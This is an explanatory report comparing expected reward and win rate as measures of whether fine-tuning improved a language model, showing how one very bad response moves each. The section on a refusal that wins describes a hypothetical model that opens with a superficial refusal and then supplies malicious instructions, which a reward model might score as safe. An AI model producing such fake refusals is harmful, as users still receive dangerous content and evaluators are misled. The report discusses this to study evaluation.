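# Expected reward and win rate as measures of whether fine-tuning improved a language model, and how one very bad response affects each

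## What expected reward and win rate measure

Fine-tuning is further training that changes how an existing language model responds, usually to make its answers more useful or safer. To judge whether the new model is better than the original, evaluators mostly use one of two measures. Expected reward is the average score of a model's responses. Win rate is how often one model's response beats the other's on the same prompt. A single very bad response can make the new model better by one measure and worse by the other.

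Jansen's *What If Chain-of-Thought Is Not Enough?* (2026) reports a typical comparison. He fine-tuned five sizes of the Qwen3.5 model to work through decisions in a fixed format by naming the options, weighting the criteria and adding up the scores. He put the same 100 questions to each model before and after fine-tuning, and had a Google model pick the better answer in each pair. It picked the fine-tuned answer 98 times for the smallest model and 61 times for the largest. Both models improved by the rule of thumb in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), which counts a win rate above 55% as a meaningful improvement and one above 65% as a strong one. But win rate doesn't measure how much better or worse each answer is. The largest model's 39 losing answers could all be slightly worse than the originals, or 38 could be slightly worse and one disastrous.

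### Policies, rewards and judges

A prompt is the text a user sends, and a response is the text the model returns. The same model can return different responses to the same prompt because it generates each piece of text partly at random. This report therefore treats the model as a policy, which is a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. The base policy is the model before the fine-tuning being evaluated, though it may already have had a lot of other training. The fine-tuned policy is the model after that fine-tuning. These terms come from the training method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) is a book-length introduction to it.

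A reward is a number that scores one response to one prompt. It can come from a person, a rubric, or a reward model. A reward model is a model trained to output these scores, usually from records of which of two responses people preferred. A judge is a person or model that picks the better of two responses or grades a single response.

### The two formulas

Write $x$ for a prompt, $\pi$ for the fine-tuned policy, $\pi_0$ for the base policy and $r(x,y)$ for the reward of response $y$. The expected reward of the fine-tuned policy is

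$$R(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\,[\,r(x,y)\,]$$

In words: draw a prompt from the population of interest, let the policy respond, score the response, and average over endless repetitions. The effect of fine-tuning is $R(\pi)-R(\pi_0)$. For the win rate, draw one prompt and a response from each policy, $y$ from the fine-tuned and $y_0$ from the base:

$$W=\Pr[\,r(x,y)>r(x,y_0)\,]+\tfrac12\Pr[\,r(x,y)=r(x,y_0)\,]$$

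*Faster WIND* (Yang, Mei and colleagues, 2024) and *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) both define win rate this way, counting a tie as half a win. Two policies' win rates against each other then add up to 100%, and a policy compared with itself gets exactly 50%.

In practice an evaluator has $n$ prompts. On each one the paired difference $d_i$ is the reward of the fine-tuned response minus that of the base response, and the two estimates are

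$$\hat D=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i \qquad\qquad \hat W=\frac{\#\{d_i>0\}+\tfrac12\,\#\{d_i=0\}}{n}$$

where $\#$ counts the prompts that meet the condition. Both start from the same list of differences, but $\hat D$ uses their sizes and $\hat W$ only their signs. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026), a study of how models read bar charts, uses nearly the same pair of statistics. Its explanation carries over: the mean measures how large an advantage is, and the fraction of positive differences measures how consistently it holds from case to case.

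Pairing scores by prompt matters more for the win rate than for the average. The mean of the differences equals the difference of the means, so an evaluator can compute $\hat D$ without knowing which score belongs to which prompt. Computing $\hat W$ requires the pairing. Suppose the base policy scores 10 on an easy prompt and 0 on a hard one, and the fine-tuned policy scores 11 and 1. The fine-tuned policy wins on both prompts. If every fine-tuned score is compared with every base score, it wins only three of the four comparisons, because its answer to the hard prompt loses to the base policy's answer to the easy one. That loss is due to the difference in difficulty between the prompts, not to a difference between the policies.

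Some published win rates are calculated from the mean reward difference instead of counted. Haque, Islam and Karray (2026), in *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents*, compared small models before and after reinforcement learning on 200 held-out prompts. To get a "win rate", they divided the mean reward difference by the combined spread of the two sets of scores and used the normal distribution to convert the result to a percentage. One model gained 1.355 points on simple stories, which became a win rate of 59.9%; another gained 0.724 points with a smaller spread, which became 59.7%. The calculation treats the two scores as independent draws from normal distributions, so differences in difficulty between prompts inflate the spread and push the win rate towards 50%. The formula also returns less than 50% whenever the mean difference is negative, so finding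 out whether win rate and mean reward disagree requires counting wins.

Evaluators often sample several responses per prompt because the score from a single response depends a lot on chance. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends averaging the scores within each question and treating that average as one data point, since several answers to one question are not independent observations. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that extra samples are usually worth having because, in paired comparisons, variation between answers to the same question typically added more noise than the choice of questions.

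The win rate on a prompt is the average result of comparing each of one policy's responses with each of the other's. Averaging each policy's rewards first and then comparing the averages gives a different quantity. If three fine-tuned responses to a prompt score 1, 1 and −100 and three base responses all score 0, comparing individual responses gives the fine-tuned policy a win rate of two-thirds on that prompt, while comparing averages counts the prompt as a loss.

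### Wins from scores and wins from verdicts

In the formulas above, the response with the higher reward wins. A judge can also pick the winner directly, without rewards. *Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) defines the win rate more generally as the probability that the judge prefers the fine-tuned response, averaged over prompts and over both policies' responses. Evaluators estimate it by collecting verdicts. Jansen's counts are of this kind, and they come with no $\hat D$ because a verdict alone doesn't measure how much better one response is than the other.

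A judge's verdict can also depend on which response it sees first. This error can't affect a reward model's scores, because the model scores each response alone. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026), three judge models saw each pair in both orders. One contradicted itself by choosing the same position both times on 23.8% of pairs, and the other two did so on about 15%. There is no agreed way to handle such pairs. *West-of-N* (2024) averages the two verdicts, which counts a contradiction as half a win, while *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) excludes contradictory pairs, which reduces the denominator of the win rate.

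Ties raise the same difficulty, and the rule for counting them can change the win rate a lot. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) compared a policy trained with reinforcement learning against its base model. By majority vote, human annotators gave the policy 50.7% wins and 8.7% losses, with about 41% going to neither side. Four model judges, also by majority vote, gave it 63.3% wins, 23.3% ties and 13.3% losses. Three common rules for counting ties produce the following win rates.

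| Rule for ties | Human majority | Model majority |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count only wins | 50.7% | 63.3% |
| Count a tie as half a win | 71.0% | 75.0% |
| Drop ties | 85.4% | 82.6% |

The human annotators look less impressed than the model judges under two of the rules and more impressed under the other.

A win rate also depends on the opponent. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) compares each trained model with the model it was trained from, which is the relevant comparison for judging whether fine-tuning helped. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) uses a standard benchmark, AlpacaEval 2.0, but replaces the usual opponent with two other OpenAI models, so it warns that its figures are not comparable with those on the public leaderboard or in other papers.

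### The Bradley–Terry model

Most reward models learn from verdicts, so their makers need a rule that connects the two. The usual one dates from 1952 and became, in the words of the RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, "the backbone of reward modeling". The Bradley–Terry model assumes that the chance of winning depends only on the gap between the two rewards, through the logistic function:

$$\Pr[\,y\text{ beats }y_0\,]=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y)-r(x,y_0))}}$$

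If two models have equal scores, each has an even chance of winning. A model whose score is higher by 1 has about a 73% chance, and one whose score is higher by 2 has about an 88% chance. Jansen fitted these scores to all his comparisons at once, and the largest model's score rose by 0.447 with fine-tuning. By the formula, that gives the fine-tuned model a 61% chance of beating the original, which matches the raw count.

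The formula uses only the differences between rewards, so adding a constant to every reward doesn't change its predictions. For this reason, Haque and colleagues compare reward differences between their configurations rather than absolute scores. With the formula, a win rate computed from rewards can also include fractional wins. A one-point lead can count as 0.73 of a win, whereas Yang and colleagues would count it as a whole win.

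Zhang and Ranganath point out that, if the assumption holds, average reward is, up to a constant, the average log-odds of winning (the logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing). Win rate is the average chance of winning. As a response's chance of winning approaches its minimum of zero, its log-odds fall without limit.

The assumption is strong, though. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, Bradley–Terry requires A to beat C about 78% of the time, because the odds multiply (1.5 times 2.33 is 3.5). Real judges' preferences don't have to follow this rule. Judges may even prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, a pattern that the model cannot represent, as *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) notes. Those win rates still exist, but no set of rewards would reproduce them, so there is nothing for an expected reward to average.

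### Best-of-n and KL divergence

Best-of-n improves responses without any training by drawing n responses from a policy and returning the one with the highest reward. If the same reward decides the winner and there are no ties, its win rate against a single response from the same policy is n/(n + 1), because each of the n + 1 random draws is equally likely to be the best. Best-of-4 therefore wins 80% of the time, however widely the rewards vary, but its gain in expected reward depends on that variation. Sriraman and Block reopened a dispute over whether best-of-n is optimal, in which the choice of metric is central.

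KL divergence measures how far fine-tuning has moved the policy's response probabilities:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right]$$

The divergence is zero when the two policies are identical. If every response the fine-tuned policy gives is twice as likely under it as under the base, the divergence is log 2, about 0.69. Many training methods subtract a multiple of the divergence from the reward to keep the fine-tuned policy close to the base. The divergence measures only how far the policy has moved, and a policy can move a long way and get worse.

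### When rewards are only 0 or 1

On many tasks a response is simply right or wrong, and the reward is 1 or 0. The two metrics then cannot disagree. A paired difference can only be 1, 0 or −1, and the matching credit towards the win rate is 1, ½ or 0, which is always (1 + d)/2. Averaging over prompts and responses gives

$$W=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,[\,R(\pi)-R(\pi_0)\,]$$

When answers are scored only as correct or incorrect and ties count as half a win, a policy that goes from 60% to 70% correct has a win rate of 55% against its earlier version, whichever questions it gained or lost. An evaluator that drops ties would instead report a win rate of 100% if the policy gained ten questions in every hundred and lost none, and 67% if it gained twenty and lost ten. Both figures are still above 50%, so win rate and average reward both show an improvement. The two metrics can conflict only when rewards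 have at least three levels, because one loss can then be larger than one win.

### An example with 200 prompts

In an invented example with that property, an evaluator gives 200 prompts to a base policy and a fine-tuned policy, takes one response per prompt from each, and scores every response on a graded scale.

| Number of prompts | Paired difference (fine-tuned minus base) | Better response |
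| --- | --- | --- |
| 120 | +1 | Fine-tuned |
| 79 | −1 | Base |
| 1 | −100 | Base |

The last row comes from a very bad response, meaning a rare one that earns far less reward, or does far more real harm, than an ordinary poor response. The data contain no ties, so the win rate is 60% under any of the tie rules, but the mean paired difference is −0.295 points.

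## How far one very bad response can move each metric

The two metrics disagree in the example only because of one prompt. On the other 199 prompts, the mean paired difference is about +0.21 and the win rate is 60.3%, so both metrics favour the fine-tuned policy. Including that one prompt lowers the win rate by 0.3 percentage points and makes the mean difference negative.

Prompt $i$ contributes its paired difference $d_i$ to the mean and a credit $s_i$ of 1, ½ or 0 to the win rate. Suppose one fine-tuned response changes and all the others stay the same, so that its paired difference goes from $d$ to $d'$ and its credit from $s$ to $s'$. The two metrics then change by

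$$\Delta\hat D=\frac{d'-d}{n}\qquad\qquad \Delta\hat W=\frac{s'-s}{n},\quad\text{so}\quad |\Delta\hat W|\le\frac1n$$

The credit for one prompt cannot change by more than 1, so with 200 prompts, one response can move the win rate by at most half a percentage point. That happens only if the response goes from a win to a loss or back. If the response was already losing, making it worse has no effect on the win rate. Mean reward has no such limit. A response whose reward falls by 100 points lowers the mean by 0.5 points, and one whose reward falls by 10,000 points lowers it by 50.

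The bound also holds for the fractional wins that the Bradley–Terry formula produces, because the logistic function always gives a value between 0 and 1. With fractional wins, the example's win rate is 54.5%. Replacing the 100-point loss with a 1-point loss raises it only to 54.6%.

Sampling more responses per prompt reduces the effect of one very bad response on both metrics. If each policy gives $k$ responses to every prompt and the evaluator compares all $k^2$ pairs, each response is in $k$ of those pairs. Changing one response can then move the win rate by at most $1/(nk)$, and it moves the mean by the change in that response's reward divided by $nk$. If the evaluator instead averages each policy's rewards on a prompt before comparing them, one response can move the win rate by as much as $1/n$. In the earlier case of responses scoring 1, 1 and −100, the bad response alone turns the prompt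 from a win into a loss, which lowers the win rate by the full $1/n$.

### The size of the worst loss

In the example, the 120 wins add 120 points, the 79 ordinary losses subtract 79 and the very bad response subtracts 100. The total is −59, and dividing by 200 gives −0.295. If the worst loss were $L$ points instead of 100, the mean would be

$$\hat D=\frac{120-79-L}{200}=\frac{41-L}{200}$$

| Worst loss (points) | Mean paired difference | Win rate |
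| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | +0.200 | 60% |
| 10 | +0.155 | 60% |
| 41 | 0 | 60% |
| 100 | −0.295 | 60% |
| 1,000 | −4.795 | 60% |

The mean changes sign at 41 points because that is the fine-tuned policy's total lead on the other 199 prompts. A larger test would give it a larger lead. With 2,000 prompts, the same mix of ordinary wins and losses and still only one failure, that failure would have to cost about 410 points to cancel the gains. (Whether 200 prompts are enough to distinguish −0.295 from zero is a separate question.)

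Reversing the win-rate result takes many more responses. Twenty of the 120 wins would have to become losses to bring the win rate down to 50%, and a twenty-first would put the base policy ahead. When there are no ties, a win rate above 50% means that the median paired difference is positive, and the median doesn't depend on how large the worst loss is. In the example, the median is +1.

A limit on each response's influence doesn't protect a close result, though. If the fine-tuned policy had won 101 of the 200 prompts, changing two of those wins to losses would put it behind. The same can happen with many more comparisons. Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard that ranks models by people's votes between pairs of responses. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) found that removing two of its 57,477 votes changed the top-ranked model from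 one version of GPT-4 to another. In a different set of 3,355 comparisons, the top model changed only after 92 were removed. Chatbot Arena's leading models were nearly tied, so two votes were enough to reorder them, even though a vote for a much better answer counts no more than a vote for a slightly better one.

### Why some researchers preferred to count wins

Some researchers argue against using the mean at all because it is sensitive to extreme scores. Peyrard, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Better than Average*, compared three ways of ranking language systems tested on the same items: by mean score, by median score, and by a Bradley–Terry model fitted to which system scored higher on each item. With only two systems, the Bradley–Terry ranking puts the one that wins more items first, so it agrees with the win rate.

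In 2,880 simulated evaluations where each system's true strength was known, adding outliers made rankings by mean unreliable but did not affect rankings by median or Bradley–Terry. In a reanalysis of 296 real evaluations of summarisation, translation, image captioning and dialogue, the mean and Bradley–Terry ranked different systems first in 40% of cases.

That 40% overstates how often outliers matter. The Bradley–Terry ranking also differs from the mean because it compares systems item by item, and Peyrard and colleagues concluded that this pairing had the stronger effect. The mean and the median both ignore the pairing, so they attributed disagreements between those two to outliers. The best system by the mean differed from the best by the median in 18% of the evaluations.

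They recommended replacing the mean with Bradley–Terry. They argued that anyone who trusts the mean when the two conflict must believe that the better system does worse on most test items, and in that case the test itself needs fixing. For example, if hard items matter more than easy ones, most of the test items should be hard.

This argument is reasonable when an extreme score comes from a faulty metric or an unrepresentative test, but it is weaker when the score is accurate. A policy can give most users slightly better answers while seriously harming a few, and it will then win most comparisons on a test that represents its users. Filling most of the test with dangerous failures would lower the win rate, but the test would no longer represent ordinary use.

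### How common the failures have to be

The example has one failure in 200 prompts. More generally, suppose the fine-tuned policy gives a very bad response with probability $p$ and always loses by $L$ points when it does. On all other prompts it has an average gain of $g$ points and a win rate of $w$. Then

$$\text{mean difference}=(1-p)\,g-pL\qquad\qquad \text{win rate}=(1-p)\,w$$

The mean is negative when $p$ is greater than $g/(g+L)$. The win rate is below 50% when $p$ is greater than $1-1/(2w)$, whatever the size of the loss.

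With $g=0.2$, $w=0.6$ and $L=100$, the mean difference turns negative once the failure rate exceeds about 0.2%, or one prompt in 501. The win rate stays above 50% until the failure rate reaches 16.7%, or one in six. Between those rates, fine-tuning is an improvement by win rate but not by mean difference. At a failure rate of 1%, the win rate is 59.4% and the mean difference is −0.80. At 10%, the win rate is still 54%, but the mean difference is −9.82.

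At the example's failure rate of 0.5%, the formulas give a mean of −0.301 and a win rate of 59.7%. The example's figures are slightly higher because its 199 ordinary prompts have a win rate of 60.3%, while the formulas assume 60%.

Larger losses widen the range of disagreement from below:

| Loss when the policy fails | Failure rate at which the mean turns negative | Failure rate at which the win rate falls below 50% |
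| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 point | 1 in 6 | 1 in 6 |
| 10 points | 1 in 51 | 1 in 6 |
| 100 points | 1 in 501 | 1 in 6 |
| 1,000 points | 1 in 5,001 | 1 in 6 |

In the top row, the metrics never disagree because ordinary differences of +1 or −1 make every win and loss the same size. Wins and losses are also the same size when rewards are only 0 or 1.

The two metrics can still disagree when the fine-tuned policy is better on ordinary prompts. Suppose it beats the base policy by one point on every ordinary prompt, so that $g$ and $w$ are both 1. A 100-point failure on more than one prompt in 101 makes the mean negative, while the win rate stays above 50% until the policy fails on half of all prompts. The metrics now disagree at failure rates between about 1% and 50%. Being better on ordinary prompts raises both thresholds, but it raises the win rate's threshold by far more.

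Only the ratio of $L$ to $g$, the size of a failure relative to an ordinary difference, affects where the mean changes sign. Dividing every reward by 100 would shrink the 100-point failure to 1 point and the ordinary 1-point differences to 0.01 points, and the metrics would disagree over the same range. Rescaling rewards to run from 0 to 1 therefore doesn't by itself prevent the disagreement.

These calculations assume that the base policy never fails. If it fails as often and as badly as the fine-tuned policy, the two sets of failures cancel in the mean difference, even when they occur on different prompts, and only the ordinary prompts affect the result. Failures lower the mean difference only if fine-tuning makes them more frequent or more serious.

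### When fine-tuning removes a failure

Fine-tuning can also make failures rarer, and the win rate gives little credit for that. Suppose the base policy gives one very bad response in 200, and fine-tuning replaces it with one that scores 100 points higher. The other 199 responses earn the same reward as before. The mean paired difference is 100/200, or +0.5 points, which is larger than the +0.2 that the fine-tuned policy would have earned in the original example without its disaster. But the win rate is

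$$\hat W=\frac{1+\tfrac12\times199}{200}=50.25\%$$

The win rate here depends heavily on how ties are counted. Counting only wins gives 0.5%, while dropping ties leaves a single prompt and gives 100%. Counting a tie as half a win gives 50.25%, which is the most sensible of the three figures but looks like no improvement.

If fine-tuning removes failures from a fraction $q$ of prompts and leaves the rest tied, the win rate is 50% plus half of $q$. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* counts a 55% win rate as a meaningful improvement, which would require the base policy to have failed on one prompt in ten. If a model fails on one prompt in a thousand, fixing every failure raises the win rate by only 0.05 percentage points.

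The win rate can be below 50% even when fine-tuning removes a very bad response and raises the mean reward. If the two policies in the original example are swapped, the fine-tuned policy is 1 point worse on 120 prompts, 1 point better on 79 and 100 points better on one. Its mean paired difference is +0.295 but its win rate is 40%, so an evaluator who chose by win rate would keep the policy that gave the very bad response.

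### An experiment with corrupted text

In *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation*, Levtsov and Ustalov (2025) tested the same effect on real text by spoiling a small share of it. They ranked several systems instead of comparing a model before and after fine-tuning, but the arithmetic is the same.

*CEval* (Nguyen, Seifert and Schlötterer, 2024), an existing benchmark, supplied the task. It compared ways of rewriting 488 film reviews to reverse the sentiment of each with as few changes as possible. Levtsov and Ustalov used six sets of rewrites. People wrote one set, called Crowd. Two came from the language models LLaMA and Llama 2, and three from the specialised programs MICE, Crest and GBDA.

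They scored the rewrites with three standard measures of how closely a text matches a reference text:

- Edit distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. It has no maximum, because a text can always get longer.
- Word error rate makes the same kind of count for words and divides it by the length of the reference. It can exceed 1 when the output contains many extra words.
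- chrF measures how many short sequences of characters the two texts share, on a scale from 0 to 100.

Lower is better for the first two metrics, and higher is better for chrF. They also fitted a Bradley–Terry model to pairwise comparisons, in which the output closer to the reference won. They reported a strength for each competitor, with all the strengths adding up to 1. One system's chance of beating another is its own strength divided by the sum of the two systems' strengths.

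On the original outputs, the four rankings were nearly the same. Crowd came first and LLaMA fourth in all of them, and they differed only in the order of MICE and Llama 2 and the order of Crest and GBDA. Levtsov and Ustalov then copied each system's outputs, appended long random strings to a random 5% of the copied outputs, and ranked the six copies together with the six originals. Each cell below gives the original's score followed by the corrupted copy's.

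| System | Edit distance | Word error rate | chrF | Bradley–Terry strength |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crowd | 162 → 273 | 0.239 → 0.363 | 81.3 → 80.0 | 0.240 → 0.189 |
| MICE | 230 → 384 | 0.299 → 0.451 | 73.7 → 72.2 | 0.093 → 0.077 |
| Llama 2 | 274 → 438 | 0.375 → 0.592 | 70.9 → 69.1 | 0.095 → 0.078 |
| LLaMA | 298 → 485 | 0.404 → 0.657 | 68.4 → 66.4 | 0.075 → 0.059 |
| GBDA | 333 → 475 | 0.540 → 0.698 | 55.4 → 54.4 | 0.025 → 0.022 |
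| Crest | 363 → 458 | 0.477 → 0.589 | 63.3 → 62.5 | 0.023 → 0.022 |

Corrupting one output in twenty raised the average edit distance by 26% to 68%. Crowd's average rose by 111 edits, or roughly 2,200 extra edits per corrupted output. Five of the six corrupted copies ranked below every original, while Crowd's copy ranked third. Word error rates rose by 23% to 63%, and four of the corrupted copies took the bottom four places.

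The Bradley–Terry ranking changed much less. Every copy ranked below its original, but never by more than two places. The fitted strengths give each original only a 51% to 56% chance of beating its own copy. This is close to the 52.5% win rate the original would have if the copy, which is identical on 95% of the reviews, lost on the other 5%.

Average edit distance and Bradley–Terry strength can rank the same two sets of outputs in opposite orders. The corrupted copy of MICE had a worse average than all six original sets, the worst of which was Crest's. Yet the corrupted copy's Bradley–Terry strength gives it a 77% chance of beating Crest on a given review.

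### Whether the pairing or the bound gives the protection

The chrF ranking was at least as stable as the Bradley–Terry ranking, even though chrF scores each system without comparing it to the others. No system's chrF score fell by more than about 2 points, and every corrupted copy ranked immediately below its original. Unlike edit distance and word error rate, chrF has a fixed minimum and maximum, which suggests that bounded scores, and not only pairwise comparison, help keep a ranking stable.

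In Peyrard and colleagues' simulations, the median withstood outliers even though it ignored the pairing. The mean paired difference compares responses to the same prompt, but one response can still move it without limit.

The chrF result is not a clean test of the bound because only one of the two ways to compute chrF limits each output's influence to its share of the total. An evaluator can average chrF over outputs, which has this limit, or pool the character sequences from all the outputs and compute one score, which one enormously long output could dominate. *Sentence-level Aggregation of Lexical Metrics Correlates Stronger with Human Judgements than Corpus-level* (2024) describes both versions, and sacreBLEU, the software library that Levtsov and Ustalov used, offers both.

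How far chrF falls also depends on how the output is corrupted. Appending a string leaves the original rewrite intact, so the corrupted output still contains every character sequence it shared with the reference. Replacing the whole rewrite with nonsense would have lowered chrF further. But even if every corrupted Crowd output had scored zero, Crowd's average chrF would have been about 77, still higher than that of the original MICE outputs.

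The average and the win count can disagree even on a fixed scale, as another of Levtsov and Ustalov's experiments shows. They ranked nine models that had scored 63,812 online comments for toxicity on a scale from 0 to 1, and treated the models' majority vote as the correct answer. XGBoost had the lowest accuracy of the nine, at 75.4%, but the highest Bradley–Terry strength.

This happened because XGBoost answered only 0 or 1. When it was right, it beat every model that had given a more cautious answer, such as 0.98. When it was wrong, its error was 1, the largest possible, but each comparison still counted as a single loss. Its many narrow wins therefore outweighed its less frequent large errors. Its fitted chance of beating either of the two most accurate models was about 76%, close to the share of comments it classified correctly.

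Levtsov and Ustalov then made the models' mistakes more serious without making them more frequent. Whenever a model was wrong, they rounded its estimate to 0 or 1, making it wrong with full confidence. Most of the altered models fell to the bottom when ranked by average error, and they also fell when ranked by AUC, the chance that a toxic comment receives a higher score than a harmless one. For one of the two most accurate models, AUC dropped from 0.955 to 0.633, while its Bradley–Terry strength went from 0.044 to 0.036. The Bradley–Terry ranking placed most of the original models above the altered ones, so it reflected some of the damage but not how serious it was.

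According to Levtsov and Ustalov, pairwise comparisons respond only weakly to rare, large errors. This helps evaluators find promising models whose averages a few serious errors have dragged down. But they warn that it is also risky, because a 5% error rate can be a substantial difference between models. They recommend filtering out the extreme cases or using more than one metric.

Filtering out a very bad response makes sense when a software fault has padded the output with random characters. If the model produced the response itself, filtering deletes evidence of the failure. Filtering in the 200-prompt example would raise the mean from −0.295 to +0.21, and both metrics would then indicate that fine-tuning had helped.

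## Which metric answers the question being asked

An evaluator needs the win rate to know how often a user would get the better response, and expected reward to know how much value users gain or lose overall. In the 200-prompt example, the win rate favours the fine-tuned policy and expected reward favours the base policy, so the evaluator has to work out which question matters for the decision.

Some researchers defend one metric as the right one in general. Those who favor win rate start from the data evaluators usually have, a record of which response a judge preferred. Others favor expected reward because evaluators usually want to know whether fine-tuning did more good than harm.

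### The case for win rate

Zhang and Ranganath argue that win rate, broadly defined, is the only evaluation that preference data alone can justify, and they prove this from two conditions.

Preference-consistency applies to the simplest comparison, with one prompt and one fixed response from each policy. It requires the fine-tuned policy's score to rise with the probability that the judge prefers its response. Without this condition, a policy could score high even if it always gave the response the judge was less likely to prefer.

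Prevalence-consistency requires an evaluation to weight responses by how often they occur. If a policy answers like policy A 90% of the time and like policy B the other 10%, its score must be 90% of A's score plus 10% of B's. The same must hold for mixtures of prompts and of the opponent's responses.

The proof is short. For a single prompt and pair of responses, preference-consistency makes the score $h(p)$, where $p$ is the probability that the judge prefers the fine-tuned response and $h$ is some strictly increasing function. Every real evaluation is a mixture of such single cases, and prevalence-consistency requires averaging them in proportion to how often they occur:

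$$\phi_h(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\;\mathbb{E}_{y_0\sim\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\,h\big(p(x,y,y_0)\big)\,\big]$$

Zhang and Ranganath call this the h-win rate. With $h(p)=p$ it is the ordinary win rate.

Prevalence-consistency excludes more metrics than it may appear to, including the median paired difference and CVaR (conditional value at risk), the average reward within a chosen worst fraction of responses. Suppose policy A always scores 0, policy B always scores −100, and policy C answers like B 5% of the time and like A otherwise. The average reward over C's worst 5% of responses is −100, but prevalence-consistency would require −5. An evaluator who cares especially about the worst responses therefore has a reason to reject prevalence-consistency.

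### The weight of a severe loss depends on h

Under the Bradley–Terry model, expected reward also belongs to this family, with the log-odds as $h$. It differs from the ordinary win rate only in the choice of $h$, and the two conditions require only that $h$ be increasing.

The 200-prompt example shows how much that choice matters. The table uses Bradley–Terry probabilities and three versions of $h$ that Zhang and Ranganath consider. The last column gives the score when both responses always earn equal rewards, so a policy that scores above it has improved.

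| $h$ | 1-point win | 1-point loss | 100-point loss | Average over 200 prompts | Score for equal rewards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probability | 0.73 | 0.27 | about 0 | 0.545 | 0.5 |
| Logarithm | −0.31 | −1.31 | −100 | −1.21 | −0.69 |
| Log-odds | +1 | −1 | −100 | −0.295 | 0 |

Fine-tuning improved the policy by the first measure but made it worse by the other two. The logarithm penalizes even ordinary losses heavily. If the very bad response had lost by only 1 point, the log-odds average would be +0.2, but the fine-tuned policy would still score slightly lower on the logarithm, at −0.71 against −0.69.

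Different choices of $h$ stretch some ranges of probability and compress others, as Zhang and Ranganath point out, and so prioritize different kinds of improvement. Their theorem gives no reason to prefer one choice, so it cannot settle how much a severe loss should count, the point on which the two metrics disagree in the example. Under Bradley–Terry, the choice matters only between imperfect policies, because a policy that always gives the highest-reward response ranks first for every $h$.

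Any $h$ is also limited because severity can affect the score only through $p$. If a judge always prefers the better response, $p$ is 0 for both a 1-point loss and a 100-point loss, so any function of $p$ scores them the same. A less consistent judge helps only a little. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a response that is 100 points worse has a chance of winning of about 4 in 10<sup>44</sup>, which is too small to measure. If a judge compared the two responses 1,000 times and never chose the worse one, the evaluator could conclude that its chance of winning is probably below 0.3%, which puts the log-odds below about −5.8, but could not tell whether they were −6 or −100. Giving the loss any more weight requires information about how bad the response is.

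### The case for expected reward

The standard argument for averaging comes from expected-utility theory. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if a person's preferences between gambles meet a few consistency conditions, each outcome can be given a number, called its utility, so that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher average utility. Releasing a policy is a gamble because nobody knows which prompts will arrive or which responses the policy will generate.

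One of their conditions, independence, plays much the same role as prevalence-consistency. It requires that a preference between two gambles stay the same when each is mixed, in the same proportion, with a third. Both arguments therefore lead to an average weighted by how often outcomes occur, but one averages the value of each outcome and the other averages a function of the chance that a judge prefers it.

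The argument supports expected reward only if the rewards are utilities, which is a demanding premise. In the example, the evaluator would have to be indifferent between keeping the base response and accepting a gamble with a 100-in-101 chance of a response 1 point better and a 1-in-101 chance of the very bad one. An evaluator who would refuse that gamble, but would accept it if the risk were 1 in 1,001, must count the very bad response as a loss of between 100 and 1,000 points. Asking evaluators about such gambles is a practical way to check a reward scale before averaging over it.

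Sriraman and Block doubt that the premise usually holds. Most reward models learn from comparisons, and if comparisons are the only evidence about the true reward, it is unclear whether that reward is anything more than a ranking of responses. Changing the example's 100-point loss to a 10-point loss would keep every response in the same order but make the mean difference positive. If the data determine only the order, the size of the loss is arbitrary, and so is the sign of the mean difference.

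This is a good objection to averaging a reward model's scores without asking what their units mean. It is weaker when the reward measures something real, such as money lost or hours of repair work. The evaluator then knows the size of the loss, and win rate discards it.

### A refusal that wins but stays unsafe

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, defend expected reward with an example about safety. A user asks for malicious instructions. One response supplies them directly, and another supplies them after a superficial refusal such as "I cannot help with that". The second response might win every comparison with the first and still be unacceptably dangerous. Monteiro Paes and colleagues argue that expected reward avoids this problem because it measures how safe a response is in absolute terms. They add that this is especially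 useful with rubric-based rewards, where the size of the score has a clear interpretation.

The example is hypothetical, and adding numbers shows that it supports a narrower conclusion. Suppose the direct instructions score −100, the same instructions with a refusal in front score −99, and a real refusal scores 0. If fine-tuning adds only the superficial refusal, the win rate is 100% and the mean paired difference is +1. Both metrics correctly show an improvement, because the new response is slightly better. Only the fine-tuned policy's own average score, −99, shows that its responses are still dangerous.

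The problem is the choice of opponent, since the same response would have a win rate of 0% against a policy that really refuses. Expected reward helps only if the scorer detects that the refusal is superficial. A reward model that weighted the opening words too heavily might score the response near 0.

The example shows that beating the base policy is no evidence that a model is safe enough to release. To judge that, an evaluator needs either absolute scores or a comparison with acceptable responses.

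### Whether best-of-n is optimal

Theoretical studies have reached opposite conclusions about whether best-of-n is optimal because they used different metrics. Best-of-n normally relies on a reward model to choose among the n responses, and the reward model makes mistakes. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, found that these mistakes make best-of-n suboptimal for expected reward, while Sriraman and Block found it optimal for win rate.

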